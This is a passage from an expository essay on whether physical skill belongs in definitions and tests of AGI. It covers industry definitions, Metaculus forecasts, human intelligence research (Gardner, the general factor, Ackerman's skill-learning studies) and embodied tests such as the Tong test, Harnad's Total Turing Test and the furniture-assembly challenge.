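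Ng leaves out physical work because he thinks the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all *knowledge work*. He cites no survey to support this. Like Morris and colleagues, he appeals to how people use the term.

Work done through a computer could include more physical work than Ng seems to intend. People who remotely control home robots work through computers, so a judge could spend a day teaching the subject to operate a robot and then have the subject use it to clean a kitchen. A judge could also send photographs from a hallway and ask for directions to the coffee, as the experimenter in London did with Claude. Ng mentions neither possibility, but an AI that could do *any* remote job could do some housework if somebody supplied the robot.

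### Whether this is a value judgement

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that favouring the mental over the physical is a "normative choice", meaning a judgement about what is worth having. In their view, the word "intelligence" both describes behaviour and praises it, much as "health" does for the body, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities deserve the praise. They add that this decision influences which kinds of AI people build.

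Some critics call the 2023 DeepMind framework's exclusion of physical tasks unexplained and "particularly mysterious" because such tasks seem no harder to turn into measurements. "Unexplained" is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues did give reasons, but none of those reasons shows that physical tasks don't belong in the definition. It is easier to judge whether a plate is clean than whether an essay is good, but physical trials are harder to run. A tester can ask a language model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, but can't test a robot in a thousand kitchens in that time.

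A defender of the narrower definitions can admit that the choice is a value judgement and justify it by the definition's purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that value-laden assumptions are choices about which people can legitimately disagree, not flaws. Someone worried about AI that automates AI research has a good reason to leave physical skill out, because such a system could transform the world before it could do simple housework. There is an equally good reason to include physical skill when planning care for elderly people.

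Including physical skill is a value judgement too, and it looks worse when applied to people. *Unsocial Intelligence* reports that disability advocates have called standard intelligence tests ableist. A definition of general intelligence that excluded a paralysed physicist for lacking physical skill would invite the same complaint.

I think this reply shows that leaving out the body isn't arbitrary, but it is a weaker defense of the word "general". When a company announces AGI, many people will assume that the machine can do whatever a person can, and headlines rarely mention a definition's stated scope. Hendrycks and colleagues at least state in their introduction that they leave out physical abilities.

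### Economically valuable work

Definitions based on work would seem to include physical skill, since people pay for roofing and nursing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has mattered commercially. OpenAI presented Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 as support for building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

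Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant its charter's definition of AGI to include robots, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the charter three years earlier, and a company can stop building robots while still expecting AGI to control them one day.

The word "most" in OpenAI's charter definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants physical jobs to count. A bodiless AI that could do every job in Nils Nilsson's sample that is not mainly manual would do up to 14 of the 22, or 64 percent. Those jobs are only a sample, and OpenAI's definition concerns the value of work rather than the number of occupations. But if non-physical work makes up more than half of the total value, an AI could meet the definition without doing any physical work.

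Definitions based on economic value also treat the same physical task differently depending on whether someone is paid to do it. Making coffee counts as economically valuable work when a barista does it, but not when people make their own at home. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition treats other kinds of work as less valuable. Morris and colleagues raise a related concern that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a well-defined price.

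### A model Ferrari

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about AGI that seem to show how much difference requiring a robot makes. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) does not require one. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

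The rules for the general question still included the model car in March 2026, when Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, copied them. They require the system to work autonomously "when equipped with appropriate actuators". This avoids the problem of bad robot hands, because forecasters can assume suitable hardware and consider only how well the AI controls it.

The model car is a much weaker test of physical adaptation. It requires only one demonstration and sets no limit on practice, so a company could pass it by training a policy for that one kit.

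The questions differ in several other ways, as Mantic's copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* helps show, but both require a single system to meet all the conditions.

| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-chat contest | A two-hour Turing test with judges who ask difficult questions to expose the machine |
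| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Programming | Nothing | 90% of interview-level problems solved on the first try |
| Acting | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble the model car |

Oddly, only the weak question limits practice. Its video game is a test of sample efficiency, though without a body.

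By 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2026 for the weak question and April 2030 for the general one, about three and a half years later. Those forecasts predate the AI advances of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think now. The medians have also moved by far more than the gap between them. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for the weak question, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had predicted in early 2020.

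The gap reflects more than the robot requirement, because the general question also has a harder Turing test, a broader exam and a programming requirement. The general question's date depends on whichever condition AI meets last, so dropping the model car would bring the date forward only if the car were that condition. That has probably become more likely since 2020, because the strongest models of late 2026 should have little trouble with the exam or the programming problems. The long Turing test and the car are more likely to cause a delay. To isolate the robot's effect, Metaculus would have to ask the same forecasters the general question with and without the car.

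Forecasters do not always expect AGI sooner when its definition leaves out physical skill. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It asked experts and people with strong forecasting records when AI would outperform experts in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Their median answer was 2050, twenty years later than the median forecast made on Metaculus in 2025 for a system that could also assemble a model car. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters were different, but the survey's requirements for expertise, breadth and cost probably explain much of the difference.

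## Physical skill in theories and tests of human intelligence

Most definitions of AGI take people as their standard, so it is relevant whether physical skill is part of human intelligence. Psychologists disagree about this, but they have data that the debate about AI mostly lacks. They have measured whether people who think well also move well, and whether thinking ability matters more when a physical task is new.

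### Gardner's bodily intelligence

The psychologist Howard Gardner made the best-known case for counting physical skill as a form of intelligence. His *Frames of Mind* (1983, reissued 2011) argues that people have several intelligences, each "the ability to solve problems, or to create products" that at least one culture values. One is *bodily-kinesthetic intelligence*, the ability to control one's movements and handle objects skilfully, as dancers and craftspeople do. EdWeb Project's *Bodily-Kinesthetic Intelligence* gives as examples Babe Ruth, Michael Jordan and Jackie Joyner-Kersee, whose athletic gifts showed before any formal training.

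Almost any admired skill could satisfy that definition, so Gardner added stricter criteria. Brain damage should be able to destroy or spare the ability independently of others. The ability should have its own core operations, a typical course of development and a plausible evolutionary history. There should be prodigies in it, and people should be able to express it in symbols. Experiments and mental tests should support treating it as separate from other abilities.

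Bodily skill fits several of these criteria well. People with apraxia, for instance, lose the ability to make certain movements deliberately, though they may still make them involuntarily. Choreographers can write down a dance in notation, much as composers write down music.

The criterion about mental tests is the easiest to check. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a handbook chapter that Gardner co-wrote with Davis, Christodoulou and others, describes the intelligences as "relatively autonomous". If that is right, how well someone dances should be only weakly related to how well they reason or write.

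Many critics accept that people differ in bodily skill but would call it a talent rather than an intelligence. Gardner has replied that he doesn't mind the word "talent", as long as people also use it for language and mathematics. This is a dispute about the definition claim, specifically about which abilities deserve the more prestigious word, "intelligence".

Mia Keinanen, a former dancer and one of Gardner's doctoral students, asks in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence* (2025) whether the other intelligences could exist without the bodily one. If they could not, they would be much less autonomous than Gardner thought. Tests on people can't settle her question, because everyone who takes them has a body.

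### Judo, ballet and 32 mechanical teeth

In *A Holistic Test for (Artificial) General Intelligence*, Gómez-Ramírez and Kieninger (2023) turned Gardner's list into a test for machines with 74 tasks, 15 of them bodily. Among other things, the machine would have to learn the basics of soccer, swimming, climbing, judo, ballet, salsa, acting and sculpting. It would also have to play the trombone, make people laugh and learn some theology.

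Seven experts in each activity would design and mark its part of the test. Learning the basics would earn 40 percent of the marks, applying them another 40 percent, and solving a problem that requires combining them in a new way the last 20 percent. The experts would set the difficulty so that an average healthy 25-year-old with no training in the activity scores at least 6 out of 10. They would also have to make sure that nobody was controlling the machine remotely, which the rules of the coffee test don't require.

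Giving so many marks for learning is the most useful part of the design because it is meant to test physical adaptation as well as skill. The test assumes the candidate has never trained in the activity, but nothing stops a company from preparing its machine beforehand, as with the coffee test.

Hardware requirements can also exclude capable machines. Gómez-Ramírez and Kieninger admit only machines with a human form, including ten fingers, a nose and 32 teeth, so a robot on wheels that could cook in any kitchen would be excluded.

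The final score is an average over the 74 tasks, so the weight of each kind of task depends on how many are on the list. There are 15 bodily tasks but only eight in logic, mathematics and science. Even so, a machine needs a human-shaped body to take the test but can score well without using it skilfully. A clumsy humanoid with full marks on everything else and none on the bodily tasks would score about 8.0, well above the average person. If it also failed all 11 musical tasks, it would still score 6.5.

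Gómez-Ramírez and Kieninger guessed, without testing any machine, that ChatGPT would score about 4 out of 10 on their test and that other leading systems of 2023 would score at most about 1. They estimated the breadth of other tests in the same way, and put Wozniak's coffee test at 15 percent of the breadth of their own. These numbers depend on the assumption that Gardner's list covers the full range of intelligence, so they are not evidence for the list.

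### The general factor

The main evidence against Gardner's theory is a pattern that the British psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles. Psychologists call whatever the tests have in common the *general factor*, or *g*. It is a statistical summary of how scores correlate, and does not show that a single part or process in the brain produces them.

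A *correlation* measures how closely two scores go together. It is 0 if there is no linear relation and 1 if one score predicts the other perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, so scores with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variation. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If g were the only thing two tests shared, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings.

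In *Beyond g*, Visser tested whether Gardner's intelligences follow this pattern. She gave 200 people two tests for each of his eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. She reported the study in a thesis and, with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, in a 2006 article. The tests generally correlated positively with one another, and a large general factor emerged. A mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from Gardner's "naturalistic" domain were among those most closely tied to it. These results count against the theory as a whole, since the abilities were supposed to be largely independent.

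Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with general ability, but neither bodily test did, nor did the musical tests. In this sample of 200 people, a correlation above about 0.14 would normally count as significant, so each bodily test shared less than about 2 percent of its variation with general ability.

Gardner's supporters and critics can both cite this near-zero correlation. His theory predicts it for an autonomous intelligence, but a critic would also expect it of an ability that isn't a form of intelligence at all. A correlation near zero shows that two abilities are separate, not that both are forms of intelligence.

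Other studies have found a closer connection. In *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests* (Ree and Carretta, 1995), 354 US Air Force recruits took four written tests and three *psychomotor* tests, which measure movement guided by perception. For these, they used joysticks to follow targets on a screen. The written tests had an average loading of 0.82 on g, and the joystick scores averaged 0.34. If g were all the tests had in common, two written tests would correlate at about 0.67, and a written test and a joystick score at about 0.28.

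Those figures include a large correction for selection. The Air Force had already rejected applicants with low scores on the written tests, and correlations usually look weaker in a group that is missing one end of the range. For example, the correlation between arithmetic reasoning and one two-handed tracking score was 0.19 among the recruits, but Ree and Carretta estimated that it would be 0.36 in the wider population.

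*Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability* (Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre, *Cognitive Psychology*, 2000) found a much stronger link. In the study, 161 paid participants aged 18 to 27 took 18 computerised motor tests with joysticks and pedals, along with a long set of cognitive tests. The factor common to the motor tests correlated at 0.69 with general cognitive ability.

Much of the difference between 0.69 and nearly zero probably comes from what the researchers measured. Chaiken and colleagues compared what many tests had in common with what many others had in common, which removes most of the random error that weakens a correlation between single tests. Their motor tasks were also new to the participants. Some required following two rules at once with different limbs, and these were the tasks most closely tied to the general motor factor. Chaiken and colleagues did not emphasise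 strength, stamina, steadiness or dexterity, and they suggest that people may have these abilities in mind when they think of physical and mental ability as separate.

For an embodied test, the choice of task matters more than whether the task is physical. Figuring out how to use an unfamiliar control with both hands seems to require much the same ability as a reasoning test, but balancing on one leg may require hardly any of it.

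### The body in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Many modern intelligence tests are based on *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The top layer is g, the middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom layer contains the narrow abilities that each broad ability covers. For example, visual processing includes the ability to find a path quickly through a complicated picture.

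Physical abilities have an uncertain place in this scheme. Carroll's large 1993 survey of test data has a chapter on psychomotor abilities, but he left them out of his main diagram of cognitive abilities. Later versions, especially those of the psychologist Kevin McGrew, tentatively add several broad abilities. *Psychomotor* ability includes finger dexterity, coordination of several limbs and precise control. *Kinesthetic* ability means sensing one's own position and movement, and *tactile* ability means interpreting touch.

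Anyone who bases a definition of AGI on the theory therefore has to decide whether to keep these abilities. The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues uses the theory but omits motor skill and touch. McGrew is a co-author, so the omission was almost certainly deliberate. The evidence for the physical abilities is tentative, which would have been a reason to leave them out.

The theory doesn't require a definition of AGI to include physical abilities. Its psychomotor category includes muscular strength, and some versions list smell as a broad ability, but few people would deny that a machine was AGI because it couldn't smell. The theory describes how people differ, and whoever defines AGI still has to decide which of those differences matter.

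### Learning a new motor task

A company can have a robot practise a task as much as it likes, so it matters whether general ability shows more in a beginner's performance or in a practised one. If it shows mainly in a beginner's, an embodied test should give more weight to how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks than familiar ones.

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed that people learn a task in three stages. At first, they have to understand the task and try out strategies, so general ability matters most. Next, they turn a strategy into a routine, and how fast they handle simple information matters more. Finally, the routine runs almost automatically, and the remaining differences between people come mainly from how fast they can move. Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, describes two tests of this idea that he first published in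 1988.

In the simpler experiment, 100 students saw a two-letter code on a screen, such as "MM" for the middle key of the middle row, and pressed the matching key on a number pad. Over 810 trials, their average response time fell from 1.25 seconds to 0.73. The correlation between their speed and their general ability was moderate at first and fell with practice, while the correlation with simple reaction speed rose.

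In the harder experiment, 65 students played an air-traffic game for three hours, landing planes with keystrokes while obeying six rules, such as which planes could use a short runway in a given wind. They became about three times as fast at responding to a change in the wind. As they practised, reasoning ability again seemed to matter less and reaction speed more.

Hambrick (1998), in a critical summary of Ackerman's 1988 paper, points out that many of its trends were not statistically significant, including the declining importance of general ability in the air-traffic game. The theory's middle stage has the weakest support, since the correlation between performance and speed of handling simple information changed significantly in only three of the eight experiments. But the decline for general ability appeared in six of them, and Hambrick accepts that general ability becomes less important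 with practice.

Still, these experiments are weak evidence about physical tasks, because the students only pressed keys and almost everything they had to learn was mental. Ackerman also re-examined older experiments in which people moved aircraft-style controls or kept a pointer on a rotating target. Speed of arm movement mattered more as people practised, as he expected, but he could not use those data to check general ability directly.

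Chaiken and colleagues made that check, and their result goes against Ackerman's. They had people practise four of the motor tests over seven sessions, spending eight to ten minutes on each test per session. In one test, which involved shooting down helicopters, the average share hit rose from 31 to 79 percent. For each session, they estimated how strongly performance across the four tests depended on general ability and on *processing speed*, the speed of simple mental operations such as spotting a matching number. The weights in the table can be read much like correlations.

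| Session | General ability | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Processing speed became much more important, but general ability became only slightly less important. The fall from 0.71 to 0.65 is too small to mean much with about 140 people.

Chaiken and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have practised enough for general ability to become less important. This is possible, but by the last sessions participants had stopped clearly improving on two of the four tests, including the helicopter one. In Ackerman's key-pressing task, general ability also became less important after what must have been less than half an hour of actual responding.

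Their other suggestion, that the tasks were different in kind, looks more promising. Ackerman's theory predicts that general ability stays important when the right response keeps changing, because people can't turn such a task into a routine. Playing a game with moving targets may never become as automatic as pressing a fixed set of keys. But the direct evidence for this prediction is poor. When Ackerman compared a consistent version of a task with a varied one, general ability mattered more in the varied version at first, but Hambrick found that its importance declined at a very similar rate in both.

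It is also unclear what "learning faster" means. Ackerman later had 86 students play the air-traffic game for four hours. The average time per plane landed fell from 22.2 to 9.9 seconds, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, fell from 8.8 to 1.35. If students kept their place in the group, one who started a standard deviation faster than average would go from about 13 seconds to 8.5. One who started a standard deviation slower would go from about 31 to 11, improving by more seconds but remaining slower.

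With a pass mark of 12 seconds, the faster student passes almost at once, and the slower one needs much of the four hours. But the slower student improves by 20 seconds and the faster one by only 5. An embodied test that rewarded improvement would rank them in the opposite order from one that rewarded reaching the pass mark quickly. General ability predicted who started ahead in this game, but not necessarily who would improve most. Voelkle, Wittmann and Ackerman (2006) note in *Abilities and skill acquisition* that most researchers assume ability and skill acquisition are related, but that the relation has caused many controversies.

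On balance, the human evidence modestly supports counting adaptation over skill. General ability usually predicts people's first attempts at a task at least as well as their practised ones, and often better when the task is simple and unchanging. But Chaiken and colleagues' results show that practised performance on a demanding motor task can still reveal a lot about a person's general ability, so a test that ignored practised performance would lose information.

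### From people to machines

All these correlations describe differences among people, who have similar brains and bodies and grow up handling objects. They don't show that one ability requires another. A person who scores high in mathematics is unlikely to have a very poor memory, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A robot's physical skill, or lack of it, is therefore not evidence of how well it reasons.

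Researchers could look for a general factor among machines by giving many systems the same tests. They might well find one, but it could have a different cause than in humans. A company with a large budget can train a model on mathematics, conversation and robot data, so its model would do well on all three even if learning one didn't help with the others.

Ackerman's account of practice may not apply to robots either. A person who becomes skilled at an unfamiliar machine usually has to work out how to operate it first, and this stage draws on general ability. A robot that learns from teleoperation can skip it because its human operators have already worked out what to do.

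## The Tong test and the claim that intelligence needs a body

Studies of people have not settled whether intelligence depends on having a body. Some AI researchers argue that it does, or that nobody can judge a machine's intelligence without watching it interact with objects and people. A group in Beijing designed a test of AGI around these interactions and called it the Tong test, after the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".

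### What the Tong test requires

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, separate two kinds of generality. An ordinary AI model is general if it does well on new data for a task it already knows, such as labelling photographs it has never seen. An AGI should also cope with tasks that nobody planned for. A household robot, for example, might come across a crying baby, or a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled cup of coffee. Peng and colleagues want a test to look for five characteristics:

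- *Infinite tasks*: the system can do an unlimited variety of tasks that nobody defined in advance.
- *Self-driven task generation*: it works out for itself what needs doing.
- *Value alignment*: human values guide what it chooses to do.
- *Causal understanding*: it grasps how physical and social rules limit its options, as a monkey does when it climbs for a banana it can't reach by jumping.
- *Embodiment*: it acts through a body, which may be physical or virtual.

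Peng and colleagues argue for infinite tasks because if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, then so are 101, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. Any real test can only include so many tasks, and they accept that theirs would use a finite sample.

Value alignment is an odd requirement for intelligence, because a cruel person can be highly intelligent, and a robot that hands sharp scissors to a toddler on request may have understood the request perfectly. Including values makes sense if the test is meant to decide whether to let the machine into a home.

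Peng and colleagues similarly justify embodiment by arguing that AGI's purpose is to serve human society, so it must be able to take part in daily life and industry. This argument supports the definition claim, that physical ability is part of intelligence, only for someone who already wants "AGI" to mean a useful helper. They also make the evidence claim, that physical tasks are a good test of whether a system is intelligent. They think a system can properly show common sense or the ability to read intentions only in a setting with objects and other people.

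According to Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the test looked "fairly reasonable" but called it a test of "human-capable AGI", not of AGI in general. A machine that reasoned well but did not understand human households could fail it.

### Generated tasks and scores for values

The Tong test defines a task as a pair of sets, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each set contains every state of the simulated world that shares certain features. For example, the task "fill the cup" starts from any state in which the cup is empty and ends in any state in which it is full, wherever the chairs are. Features can also be social, such as where another person believes the cup is. Software combines objects, states and actions into new tasks, then builds a 3D scene for each one.

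Peng and colleagues want fresh scenes for every test so that nobody can memorise them. A company could still train on millions of scenes from the same generator, and Peng and colleagues say the scenes can be used for training as well as testing. New arrangements of familiar furniture also leave out anything in a real home that the designers didn't model.

The Tong test sorts abilities into five dimensions: vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Each has five levels, based partly on child development milestones. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 vision and level 3 motor skills and reasoning. A system's level in each dimension is the highest level required by any task it can complete. A sixth score covers values, which also have five levels, from survival needs up to the good of a group.

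To score a system's values, the tester puts it in a scene without telling it what to do. For example, the tester checks whether the system moves a cup that is dangerously close to the edge of a table. Moving the cup is weak evidence that the system cares about safety, because it may have seen many such cups in training. If the system leaves the cup, the result is also ambiguous, since it may not have noticed the cup. A tester would need many different hazards to tell these explanations apart.

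The platform also has an adapter that uses built-in software to supply an ability a model lacks. A language model can therefore take the test while the software handles its movements, so a good overall result does not necessarily show that the model has any physical skill.

### Chores from early childhood

The group published results for a small part of this plan in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They gave 17 general-purpose models eight kinds of task based on what children learn to do before they are about six. Most of the models could interpret images as well as text.

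Each model controlled a virtual person in a simulated home. At every step it received three camera views joined into one wide picture and, for most tasks, a text list of each object's name, colour and position. It then chose a command from a fixed menu, such as one to walk to an object and pick it up. The models did not have to control a hand, so the scores measure perception and decisions rather than dexterity.

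| Task | What the model has to do | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Choose a present for a parent or a sick friend | 69.1 (GPT-5) |
| Counting objects | Walk round a room and count things of a given kind | 54.0 (o3) |
| Setting tables | Arrange a cluttered table sensibly | 28.7 (GPT-5) |
| Tidying rooms | Put things where they belong | 23.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Building blocks | Copy a shape from a picture or description | 12.5 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) |
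| Preparing baggage | Pack suitable things for a trip | 12.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Arrange picture blocks to match an image | 8.0 (Grok 3) |
| Understanding buttons | Find out what each button in a room does | 5.0 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 24.5, and Llama 3.2 the lowest, 2.8. Even Gemini's average overstates its embodied ability, because 59 percent of its points came from gift selection and counting, which need only an answer in words. It averaged 13.4 on the other six tasks.

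The most interesting failures were on the button task. Each model had to press buttons and see whether a door, fan or light responded, much like working out how to use an unfamiliar coffeemaker. The task takes no dexterity, yet nine of the 17 models scored zero. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no separate memory system, which may have hurt their performance because the task depends on remembering what each button did.

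These scores don't measure how far the models were from a child's ability. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could do the tasks reliably but didn't test any. A six-year-old would probably set a real table better than GPT-5 set the virtual one, but might do much worse when choosing commands from a menu. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so an average of 24.5 doesn't mean a quarter of a child's ability. And since nearly all the tasks came with instructions, the study reveals little about values or self-direction.

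### The leaderboard in late 2026

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which runs the Tong test, ranks models online. In late November 2026, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* still listed the top five from the 2025 study, with the same scores and no models from 2026.

Newer models might do far better, especially with the buttons. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules. Wu (吴, 2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that OpenAI had adapted to let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A model without a body can evidently learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

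A second ranking, in BIGAI's *General Testing*, does include people. They scored 74.7, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.7. The figures come from He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*. Their software explored ten simulated scenes and generated 87,876 tasks. They tested eight models on 848 of these tasks and used seven people as a baseline.

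People identified objects correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the best model. But every model beat people at counting reflections in mirrors. Most scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero. People often counted the real objects instead, while the models took the wording literally. Without this task, people's lead over o3 grows from 7 points to about 11.

The second ranking isn't much of an embodied test because it covers only questions about what is in a scene. He and colleagues tested navigation separately, with only two models and no human participants. GPT-4o found its target within ten steps 62 percent of the time. o1 did so 38 percent of the time and often walked away from a target it had already seen.

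### Pen pals and robots

The philosophical argument for testing a machine with a body is older than any of these models. *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, a 1991 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, begins with the problem of other minds. Nobody can check directly whether someone else has a mind, so people judge by behaviour. Harnad thought Turing's conversation test covered too little behaviour, because a machine could pass by doing only what a pen pal does.

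Harnad was responding to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules. The replies may be perfect even though the person understands none of them. Harnad concluded that a machine could pass Turing's test by manipulating symbols without understanding them.

Harnad's *Total Turing Test* requires a machine to do everything an ordinary person can do with words, objects and people. He thinks Searle's Chinese room argument fails against a robot that can do this, because a camera that turns light into signals is not following rules about symbols, so the person in the room couldn't do the robot's whole job by following a rulebook. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad later placed this test in a hierarchy, above the pen-pal test and below one in which the machine's inner workings must also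 match a person's.

The related *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how words come to mean anything. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will go from one unknown word to the next forever. At least some words have to connect to things, and in Harnad's view this connection comes from being able to recognise and deal with the things the words name.

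*Chats with GPT*, a post on Harnad's blog, distinguishes a chatbot that has contact only with words from one that is also a robot. Many current models fall between the two because they also take in photographs. Such a model can connect the word "kettle" to what a kettle looks like, though it has never lifted one.

Harnad's argument is about minds and meaning rather than ability. Searle's room answers every message perfectly without understanding any of them, so a bodiless machine that proves theorems doesn't contradict Harnad. But the argument's focus on meaning also limits how much it matters for AGI, since most definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, and an ungrounded system might be able to do a great deal.

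Harnad accepts that no behaviour can prove that something has a mind. This is a problem for the robotic test, because it's unclear why handling cups should justify much more confidence than writing good letters, except that handling cups is harder to fake.

Robert French, another cognitive scientist, thinks even the conversation test is too hard. He argues in *Peeking Behind the Screen* that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a rigorous version. He compares it to testing people's strength with a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but nobody can, so the test is useless. If French is right, a machine could fail the Total Turing Test, however intelligent it was, because it never had a childhood.

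### Assembling furniture with a partner

Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, proposed a much more practical test called the Construction Challenge. It would test perception and physical action, which, according to Scientific American, Turing's test left out. According to Nautilus, it was jokingly called the "IKEA Challenge". A robot has to interpret written instructions, pick out the right piece and hold it in position while a human teammate turns the screw.

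The teammate makes the challenge harder to rehearse than assembling a model car alone, because people hesitate, drop screws and misread diagrams. Even so, it would measure physical adaptation only if the organisers brought furniture that the robot's makers had never seen. The challenge depends only on the evidence claim, so Ortiz did not need to show that intelligence requires a body. It is a good test if building furniture with a stranger reveals abilities that a written exam misses.

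### Whether AGI can emerge without a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) go further in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, an essay for an AAAI symposium. They make the development claim and say AGI cannot emerge without a body.

One of their reasons is that language leaves too much out. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that someone has cooked it and that the eater's religion allows it, and a list of every exception would be unusable. They add that any explanation of which bananas are ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten similar ones. This is true, but it shows only that somebody had to eat them. Others can learn from that experience, which is how most people know which mushrooms are poisonous.

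Their claim is also weaker than it sounds, because their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments. A model that learned by acting in a simulated house would count as embodied even if it had never touched a physical object.

They have a better reply to people who say motor control belongs to robotics and not to AGI. They point out that the same argument could also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. This is a fair challenge to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes vision and hearing but not movement.

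Tan and Jaiswal also argue in the essay that recognition of AGI will depend on consensus, since there is no agreed test for it. They predict, without citing a survey, that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI has successfully controlled a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman announced AGI based on a model without a body, but both their companies profit from the announcement. Wu reports that the ARC Prize team, which ran one of the model's most important tests, declined to call it AGI.

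Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, call it "widely recognized" that embodied AI is either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. The definitions of AGI from Google DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this view is less widely shared than they claim.

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks is more moderate than his reputation suggests. He wants researchers to ground everything in perception and action, but he also wants programs that can look after themselves "whether they are embodied or not". The world such a program has to understand could be a cloud computing service. To show how much help programs still need, he recalls a comment that the Go champion Lee Sedol had the support of a cup of coffee in his 2016 match against the program AlphaGo, which had the support of 200 engineers.

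Brooks sets four goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He refuses to turn them into a test because he expects people to game any competition. He would rather have people judge a system after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. The Tong test also draws on child development, but it gives systems the kind of score that Brooks distrusts.

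### Tyler, Hall and the blind paraplegic

In October 2009, J. Storrs Hall suggested in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* that AI might reach human intelligence the way evolution did, through tool use. He gave Wozniak's coffee test as an example. A reader, Tim Tyler, objected that a test of intelligence shouldn't involve building robot controllers. He wrote that robots are slow to build and test, and that games and puzzles are purer measures. He didn't object to measuring what robots can do, as long as nobody pretended it was "the same thing as measuring intelligence".

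In the Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, Hall replied that Tyler's view was common and had been the ruling assumption of AI from the 1950s to the 1970s. By the end of the 1960s, programs could solve puzzles and do first-year calculus. Researchers expected the rest of the mind to follow within a decade or two, because they thought a toddler should be easier to imitate than a college student. Hall compared these programs to a company with a board of directors and secretaries but no factories or workers. He argued that conscious thought is a small part of a brain that evolved to control a body.

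At a meeting on the roadmap to AGI, other researchers had already objected to Hall that a blind paraplegic is still intelligent. Hall agreed, "but only because his brain still contains all the mechanism" that evolved for the control and perception the person has lost. He considered the mental machinery for controlling a body essential because it lets people imagine and predict events and supplies the basic concepts from which they build abstract ones. He rejected the idea that having a physical body magically gives symbols their meaning.

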